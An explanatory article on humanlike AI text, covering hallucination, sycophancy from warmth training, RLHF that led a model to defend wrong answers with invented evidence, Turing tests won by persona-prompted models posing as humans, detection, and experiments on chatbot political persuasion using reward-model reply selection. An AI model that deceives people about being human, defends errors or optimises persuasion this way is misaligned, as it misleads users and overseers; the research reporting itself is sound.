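# Persuasion and misinformation risks from humanlike AI text

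## Humanlike text, persuasion and misinformation

Humanlike text is machine-generated text that readers take for a person's writing, or respond to as they would to a person. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce it on request, in almost any style and at very little cost. People use it for letters, homework, customer service and advice. Propagandists and fraudsters can use it too, and a model can mislead readers even when nobody intends it to. Researchers study how far such text changes what people believe or do, and how often its claims are false.

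### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred steps. At each step, the model takes the earlier words into account. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* illustrates this with the word *bank*, which means one thing after "the fisherman sat on" and another after "the customer entered".

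The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, most of it written by people. Human writing has grammar, tone, politeness and a good deal of certainty, and a model that predicts it well reproduces all of them. The model reproduces facts less reliably, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why mathematically in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so the model can learn them, but an obscure person's birthday may appear once or never, and it can't be predicted from other birthdays.

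Their proof treats the model as a judge of statements. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. Then test this judge on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. The rate at which the model itself generates errors obeys

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from those of its training text. Both are small for birthdays after pretraining, since every right date has 364 wrong ones beside it. A judge with nothing to go on is wrong half the time, which puts the model's own error rate near 100 percent. In a simplified setting the result becomes a rule of thumb: if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20 percent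 of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors at all.

A language model's wrong answers look just like its right ones. In an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format.

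Developers then put the model through post-training, which shapes how it behaves. In one common method, people rank several outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind that ranks high. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used this method to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, and truthfulness also improved. But people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, and training on their preferences passes this bias on to the model.

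Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model on human ratings affects people's ability to judge its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. After the training, they approved its answers 6 percentage points more often, but its accuracy hardly improved. They accepted 65.1 percent of its wrong answers, up from 41.0 percent. The model had become better at defending mistakes, sometimes with invented evidence, although nobody had trained it to deceive. The study used small models and hurried evaluators, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current chatbots.

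Most accuracy tests also encourage guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

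Training a language model to sound friendlier can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. The warm versions were wrong 7.43 percentage points more often on average, and the gap grew to about 11 points when users stated a false belief. (The abstract gives a figure of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for plain questions range from 4.9 to 8.6 points, depending on the test.) Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style caused no comparable loss, so the warmth, rather than the extra training, probably caused the errors.

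### What the terms mean

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, without force. A fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is persuading a client. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as when the coach shames the client about their body. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, count both manipulation and appeals to reason and evidence as forms of persuasion. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, since the coach may well use both in one conversation.

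Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A man who tells his family in good faith that antibiotics cure the flu is spreading misinformation. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive, as when a seller of antibiotics makes the same claim knowing it is false. Usage varies, but Shao (2025) uses the terms this way in *New sources of inaccuracy?*.

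A hallucination is a fluent but false statement that a model produces without being told to. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, one made up an answer that doesn't match the initials. It said the term most commonly meant a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", traded on the New York Stock Exchange.

Persuasiveness and truth are separate properties of a text. Plenty of false text persuades nobody, while accurate text can persuade, and can even manipulate if it plays on someone's fear or grief.

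### Three routes to harm

A person who intends to deceive can use a model to write the text, and this was already cheap in 2019. In *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements*, Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2019) adapted a freely available model to imitate speeches by political leaders. Training took under 13 hours and cost as little as $7.80. They estimated that about 90 percent of attempts on familiar topics produced coherent text, and about 60 percent of attempts at inflammatory speech produced something usable.

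**An operator steers its users.** The operator is whoever runs a chatbot and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. El-Sayed and colleagues explain why conversation suits this kind of influence: a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, a long exchange can move someone in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what is said. An operator also does not need to retrain the model. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three models to be warm, their accuracy fell as it had after training for warmth, though the drop was smaller and less consistent.

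**Models can mislead people without anyone intending it.** Shao describes two cases. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, which led to a legal dispute. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry more about errors too small to attract notice. They coin the term "careless speech" for confident answers with subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or slanted emphasis, and argue that these degrade shared knowledge over time. Their argument is plausible, but they concede that the damage is hard to measure.

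The route matters because the remedies differ. Closing a propagandist's account does not stop a chatbot from misstating an airline's refund rules. Shao points out that fact-checking and similar measures often assume a communicator with an intention, but a hallucination has no intention behind it.

Researchers disagree about whether unintended errors can be eliminated. Shao expects hallucinations to persist for as long as models work by predicting the next token. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that they are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues add that people also produce one word at a time, so this feature alone explains little. OpenAI's argument is stronger in principle, since the mathematical result concerns models straight out of pretraining. In practice, however, when Kalai and colleagues had four leading models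 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, all four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A developer that competes on accuracy scores therefore has a reason to leave out such a safeguard.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a treated group, which receives the persuasive message, or a comparison group, which receives nothing or something unrelated. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else. Any later difference in attitude is then due to the message, apart from chance variation.

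Suppose people rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 100 after an experiment. The treated group averages 62 and the comparison group 54, so the persuasive effect is 62 − 54 = 8 points.

Many researchers also ask the question beforehand. If both groups started at 53, the treated group rose by 9 points and the comparison group rose by 1 without any message, perhaps because of the day's news or because answering the question once made people think about it. The effect is still 8, but a study with no comparison group would have reported 9. The earlier answers also let researchers measure each person's change, which removes much of the noise from differences in people's initial views.

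Scales differ between studies, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Researchers compute it by squaring each person's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If answers about the tax have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 8 points is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 40 points, the same effect would be only 0.2 standard deviations.

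The result is more reliable when the groups are larger. With a standard deviation of 20 and 500 people in each group, the margin of error around the 8 points is about 2.5 points either way. With 50 people in each group, it is nearly 8 points, so the effect could be close to zero.

What the comparison group received also matters. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), 24.4 percent of people who read no article agreed with a propaganda claim, against 43.5 percent of those who read an article by GPT-3 and 47.4 percent of those who read the original, human-made propaganda. GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with no article, but were slightly less persuasive than the original propaganda.

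Detection studies also use the true positive rate, which is the share of AI-written or watermarked texts that a test flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written or unmarked texts that it wrongly flags. A watermark is a statistical pattern placed in a model's word choices.

### Early history: GPT-2 and GPT-3

Public worry about humanlike AI text dates largely from 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. GPT-2 repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample.

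OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages while outside researchers tested them. In August it reported a Cornell study in which 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects human judgment as well as the model's writing. By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its own detector caught about 95 percent of the model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. This evidence concerned credibility and did not show whether reading GPT-2's articles changed anyone's mind.

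Four years later Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, compared tweets written by GPT-3 with tweets by real Twitter users. They collected 220 tweets on eleven subjects prone to misinformation, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Half came from GPT-3 and half from people, and half of each were false. The 697 participants judged whether the tweets they saw were accurate. They recognised true tweets correctly 84 percent of the time when GPT-3 had written them and 72 percent when a person had. They also judged GPT-3's true tweets faster, in 21 seconds on average against 29, and the researchers suggest that its text was easier to read. Participants recognised false tweets less often when GPT-3 had written them (89 percent) than when a person had (92 percent).

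The title gives the second result more weight than its size warrants. The gap was three percentage points, which Spitale and colleagues acknowledge is small. In their pilot data, a gap of the same size was roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, while the advantage for true tweets was about 0.4 standard deviations. GPT-3 also failed to produce the requested falsehood in 22 of 102 attempts, and the researchers excluded those tweets. Participants judged single tweets in a quiz that had told them to look for falsehoods, a very different setting from the conversations in which later experiments measured changes of attitude.

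## Whether readers can tell AI text from human text, and why they trust it

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at once. Both try to convince the judge that they are the human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing offered the test as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. It also measures how well a program can pose as a person to someone looking for signs of a machine.

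### Turing tests with current models

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, a judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and the other to a program. The judge could question both for up to five minutes, in messages of at most 300 characters, and then chose which one seemed human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

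The programs included three language models (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which was included to check that judges could spot a weak opponent. The basic prompt told a model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A program that judges could not tell from a person would win half its games.

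| Program | Games won, all judges | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Passing as human therefore depended on prompting the model to adopt a suitable persona, which is easy for anyone who means to deceive.

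Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real people it played against. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and a program can fit that idea better than a real person. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The human players were not told to act like a slangy 19-year-old, and they might have won more often if they had been.

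Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new Prolific workers. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges chose GPT-5 with the persona prompt over the human player in 59 percent of its games, a lead that was barely statistically significant. They chose LLaMa in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent. Even with the extra time, judges could not reliably tell the two language models from humans.

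A May 2026 repetition moved the test to Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They also let the model write its own persona prompt. Judges picked the human in 17 of 36 games, picked the model in 16 and were undecided in three. With so few games, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so the judges may have had a modest ability to tell the two apart that the test missed. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the American findings depended on English or on a researcher's skill at writing prompts.

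People have done somewhat better in other versions of the game. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier version in which more than 1.5 million players chatted one-on-one for two minutes. They correctly identified their partner as human or bot in 68 percent of games overall and in 60 percent of games against a bot.

### The wrong cues

Readers are bad at telling AI text from human text, partly because they look for the wrong things. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 4,600 participants short self-descriptions like those people post to find a job, a date or a paying guest. People had written some of them, and language models of the GPT-3 generation had written the rest. Participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Neither paying them for right answers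 nor giving them immediate feedback improved their accuracy.

Yet the participants agreed with one another more often than chance would predict, so they must have shared some rules of thumb. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features associated with participants' judgments of "AI" with those associated with actual AI authorship. Nonsense and repetition did suggest AI authorship. Participants were 5 percent more likely to attribute a profile to AI if it had grammatical mistakes, although such profiles were 15 percent less likely to be AI-written. They also associated long words and unusual word pairs with AI, but most profiles with these features were written by people. Contractions, the word "I" and mentions of family made a profile seem human, though first-person speech and family topics did not indicate who had written it. A reader who looked only for nonsense and repetition would have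 been right 58.8 percent of the time.

Readers' mistakes are predictable, which makes them easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict participants' verdicts, then used it to select AI-written profiles that would seem human. New participants judged 65.7 percent of these profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7 percent of the profiles that people had written. The researchers achieved this only by selecting among the language model's outputs, without improving the model.

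Those models are now several generations old, and current ones seldom write nonsense. But readers still trusted informal language in 2026. The Finnish judges relied on wording and grammar in about a third of their decisions, most often on colloquial Finnish, and those decisions were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings.

In the American test, too, judges often cited linguistic style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can describe them too. The most accurate judges typed gibberish or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, a trick that sometimes makes a model drop its role. Few judges tried this,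 and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may have been better judges to begin with. A partner who lacked knowledge that any AI would have was also usually human.

### Readers who can tell

Some people are very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by AI. Each AI article matched a human one in title, subtitle and approximate length. But four freelancers who did not use language models for writing did little better than guessing. They labelled 57 percent of the AI articles and about 52 percent of the human ones as AI, yet rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

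Five freelancers who often used models to write or edit were far better. On the first batch of articles, they caught 93 percent of the AI texts on average and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles, which matched the best commercial detection software in the study. The vote remained accurate when the researchers had the AI articles paraphrased or told the model to write more like a human.

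The researchers had not trained these readers. The readers knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models, whereas the inexperienced freelancers believed the opposite.

This seems to contradict Jones and Bergen, who found that people who often used chatbots were no better at spotting one. Several differences between the studies could explain this. An article of several hundred words contains more evidence than a few short messages, and Jones and Bergen's chat programs were playing a character designed to seem human. Frequent users also have different habits, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day does not learn what an editor learns by correcting its prose. Russell and colleagues also found their first expert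 by testing a mixed group and then hired four more people with similar backgrounds, so their results show how well selected readers can do, rather than how well chatbot users do in general.

Skill at spotting AI text can fail on newer models. One of the five experts caught 93 percent of GPT-4o's paraphrased articles but only 17 percent of those by o1-Pro, a newer model, and none of the o1-Pro articles written to seem more human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, as the Finnish judges had. The group's vote made up for this reader's mistakes. All the models in the study date from 2024, and a list of telltale words goes out of date when developers change how their models write.

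### What trust rests on

Failing to recognise AI text is different from trusting it. The largest experiment on trust is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In its main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a second version from the person's rating of the issue, their notes or their finished paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version but did so only 23 percent of the time. About 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated both kinds of paragraph.

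On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made the writing seem 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. It made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points friendlier. To see whether this affected behaviour, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 other readers 20 pence for each paragraph they read. Readers could keep the money or send some of it to the paragraph's author, who would receive three times the amount and could return some. The amount they sent measured their trust in the author. Readers sent 1.56 pence more on average when AI had written the paragraph. They sent 2.49 pence more where AI had greatly changed the impression the writer made, and 0.58 pence more where it had changed it little.

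This is good evidence that AI writing can raise trust in a person, but it does not show which feature of the writing is responsible. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so some of the 2.49 pence may be due to poor human writing rather than any special quality of the AI text.

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that **fluency** makes readers trust a text more. In the study, 69 readers with expertise in machine learning saw three versions of research abstracts: the original, an edit by a small language model, and a version the model wrote from the full paper. Readers trusted the edited abstracts most. Better prose is a plausible reason, since editing smooths the wording and largely keeps the original content. However, the editing instructions also set a length and required a clear statement of aims and results. Readers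 gave the lowest ratings to the abstracts the model wrote itself, so fluent machine prose alone was not enough to gain their trust.

The evidence on stated confidence is less direct. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI help raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had sounded unsure and by only 2.6 points for those who already sounded confident. When the researchers later chose AI drafts that exaggerated the writer's political position less, the boost to perceived confidence shrank by 27 percent, and the boosts to perceived clarity and knowledge shrank too. Readers seem to form these impressions together, which makes it hard to change one without changing the others.

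Length alone can't explain the effect of AI rewriting. When Röttger and colleagues told the model to rewrite a paragraph without changing its length, the result still altered readers' impressions, though by less than half as much as when the model started from only a numerical rating. Extra content may matter more than extra words. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested four instructions for improving LinkedIn posts. The one that raised trust most also asked the model to add an idea that was not in the original post. The model invented this idea, and readers had no way to check it.

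**Warmth and signs of a person** make text seem human. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, asked 350 people to mark what seemed humanlike in AI outputs and then rewrite it. Participants marked apologies, opinions, friendly phrases and expressions such as "I think", but did not say how much they trusted the text. The persona prompt and the selected self-descriptions also changed how often people took AI text for human, but neither experiment measured trust. Ibrahim and colleagues varied warmth on its own, but they measured the model's accuracy, not readers' trust.

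None of these experiments compared trust in two texts with the same content and equal clarity, only one of which sounded like a person, so the gain in trust could come from humanlikeness, better writing or both. The word "humanlike" is also imprecise. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, point out that people use it for apparent reasoning, fluent conversation and simulated emotion, and that researchers know little about which of these leads to which harm.

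### When AI use is hidden, revealed or suspected

Hidden AI use does not always raise trust. Joos and colleagues showed 214 LinkedIn users real posts from before 2020 and AI-altered versions, all without labels. They found no detectable difference in trust, though they had predicted that readers would trust the altered posts more. Readers correctly judged whether AI had altered a post only 49 percent of the time, and when in doubt they assumed a person had written it.

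If AI mainly helps weak writing, this result fits the gain Röttger and colleagues found. People who post on LinkedIn tend to write carefully, which leaves less to improve, whereas the political paragraphs came from members of the public writing on randomly chosen issues. The LinkedIn study was also much smaller and used only six original posts.

People lose trust in those who reveal that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on this. Ober (2025) gives some of the figures in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Explaining that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person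 had reviewed it, did not help. Trust fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a loss of legitimacy, since people see the use of AI as a departure from how the work ought to be done. This differs from doubting the text, and their experiments measured trust in the person or organisation that used AI. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, but people may still have a reason to stay silent. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half, and human readers seldom detect undisclosed AI use.

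Suspicion alone can lower trust. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment, also led by Jakesch, with profiles of Airbnb hosts. People had written all the profiles, but participants rated hosts as less trustworthy when a label said the host had used an AI writing assistant. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. Dibia (2026) explains in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that the effect arises when readers believe that some of the texts come from AI and others do not. Similarly, Akpinar and colleagues found that their expert readers' beliefs about who had written an abstract influenced their ratings, even though the readers could not reliably tell who had.

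But labels do not always have the same effect. Joos and colleagues also cite a larger 2024 experiment in which an AI label did not significantly change how accurate or credible people found a text. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read news articles that AI had edited or largely written. A one-line notice did not lower their trust, but a detailed account of the AI's role did, even though it said that human editors had reviewed the article.

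### Whether distrust protects readers

How well it works to distrust whatever sounds like AI depends on how well the reader can recognize AI text. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 articles come from AI. At the rates Russell and colleagues measured, an inexperienced reader would distrust 57 of the AI articles and about 468 of the human ones, so only about one in nine of the distrusted articles would be AI. An experienced reader would distrust 93 AI articles and about 30 human ones. The rates for inexperienced readers come from only four people, but they are consistent with the near-chance results of Jakesch and colleagues.

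Even perfect detection of AI text would not separate true claims from false ones. In the experiment by Spitale and colleagues, people recognised true tweets more often when GPT-3 had written them, so a reader who dismissed all AI text would have rejected some of the clearest accurate information. Disclosure is also a poor filter, because the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured falls on people who admit to using AI, and deceivers have no reason to admit it.

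Dibia examined suspicion of AI authorship outside the laboratory, using 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. About 4 percent of the reviews complained of AI authorship, but 35 percent did among reviews of books about generative AI. Some reviewers had evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist, and several of them independently flagged the same book. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing. Dibia could not establish which books AI had written, so some of the suspicion about books on AI may be correct. Reviewers who cite specific evidence are more useful to other buyers than those who only dislike the style.

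Distrust is more helpful when it leads people to check. Prajod and colleagues let readers spend tokens to see the source behind an article, and readers did so more often when a notice disclosed AI use, whether or not the notice had lowered their trust. The evidence is tentative. Everyone read the articles without notices first and believed tokens were limited, so some may have saved their tokens for later. Participants also said in interviews that they checked sources mainly out of interest in the topic, and only secondarily because of how much they trusted the article.

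## Experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, was the largest test up to then of whether chatbots change people's opinions and what makes some more persuasive than others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

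Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. Conversations could last from two to ten turns, with each turn consisting of one message from each side, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. A consent form had warned participants that they might be talking to an AI, so the chatbots could have an effect without passing as human.

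### What the researchers varied

Across all conditions, a conversation shifted people's views by 9.4 points on average. The table shows how much each factor added to the persuasive effect.

| What changed | Effect before the change (points) | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, both by GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
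| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same software, companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

In the fixed-message test, some participants read a short text by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 and could not reply. Conversations with the same models were more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that nearly all its AI treatments changed attitudes, by 2.5 to 4 percent of the scale, but that an interactive chat was not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic message. The *Science* experiments were much larger and could detect smaller differences. A model can also write more in seven turns than in a 200-word message, so some of the gain may come from the amount of text rather than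 from the exchange. In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

To test the effect of model size, the researchers compared 17 models by the computing power used to pretrain them. The largest had used more than ten thousand times as much as the smallest. Differences in how developers post-train their models could hide the effect of size, so the researchers took a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them all the same training in ordinary conversation. Among these, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points.

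Among the companies' own models, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. They project that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

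Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two kinds of post-training of their own. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This had no detectable effect on persuasion. The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

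With the reward model, a small version of Llama, an open model from Meta, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported that its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which fits their headline figure of a gain of up to 51 percent from post-training. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, and such people would start without the model or the data. The companies' own models gained less from the method, possibly because their drafts resembled one another and left less to choose from.

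*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that reached the opposite result about which kind of training works. Its 835 participants read fixed texts on ten divisive issues. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over an earlier stage of the same model. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments produced no further increase. However, GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text here, whereas fixed messages from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved the British participants by 6 to 7 points. The set-ups differ too much for either result to refute the other.

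Prompting was the easiest factor to change. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic one was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use personal stories, evidence that many people agree, or arguments based on the listener's moral values (moral reframing). Another was to use deep canvassing, a method from doorstep campaigning in which the persuader draws out the person's views before arguing. The most effective instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a reported gain of 27 percent. The next best added 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. The researchers caution that such methods may work better for human persuaders, because people may see an AI as less capable of empathy.

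Researchers had worried about personalisation for years. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) warned that AI could become a "manipulation machine" that targets each person's vulnerabilities. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three forms of personalisation. They gave the model the participant's initial rating and reasons, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal data such as age, party and ideology, and let the reward model use the same data when it chose replies. None of these added more than one point. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, so the small gain suggests that mostly the same arguments work on everyone. The baseline was also demanding, since a chatbot without personal data can still adapt to the person's replies.

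The effects on fundraising were similarly modest. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed people short charity appeals, some tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailoring helped in one experiment, and in the other, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse. Appeals by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more money than appeals by people.

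### Information density

Because the instruction to use facts worked best, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract checkable claims from the chatbots' messages, and it found 466,769. The number of such claims in a conversation is its information density. Two professional fact-checkers also examined 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

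Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The reward model's effects fit this pattern. It clearly raised persuasion for open models, where it added 1.15 claims per conversation, and raised it less for the companies' models in the third experiment, where it added only about 0.3.

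Hackenburg and colleagues predicted the number of claims for each combination of model, training, instruction and personalisation, then checked how well these predictions accounted for differences in persuasion between the combinations. Information density explained 44 percent of the variation, and 75 percent among the companies' own models. These figures apply to differences between chatbot set-ups, not to why some participants change their minds and others do not.

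The evidence for this mechanism is strong but indirect. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots' instructions, not the number of claims they made, and an instruction to use facts may also make a chatbot sound more expert or write longer replies. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but it was based on only eight instructions, and its plausible range ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

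If the mechanism is right, it counts against the theory that people dismiss facts that conflict with their political identity. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* quotes two outside scholars. Ethan Porter of George Washington University takes the results as evidence that facts can persuade people even when they contradict prior beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies also finds this encouraging, but adds that apparent facts sway people whether or not those facts are accurate.

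### Why persuasive chatbots were less accurate

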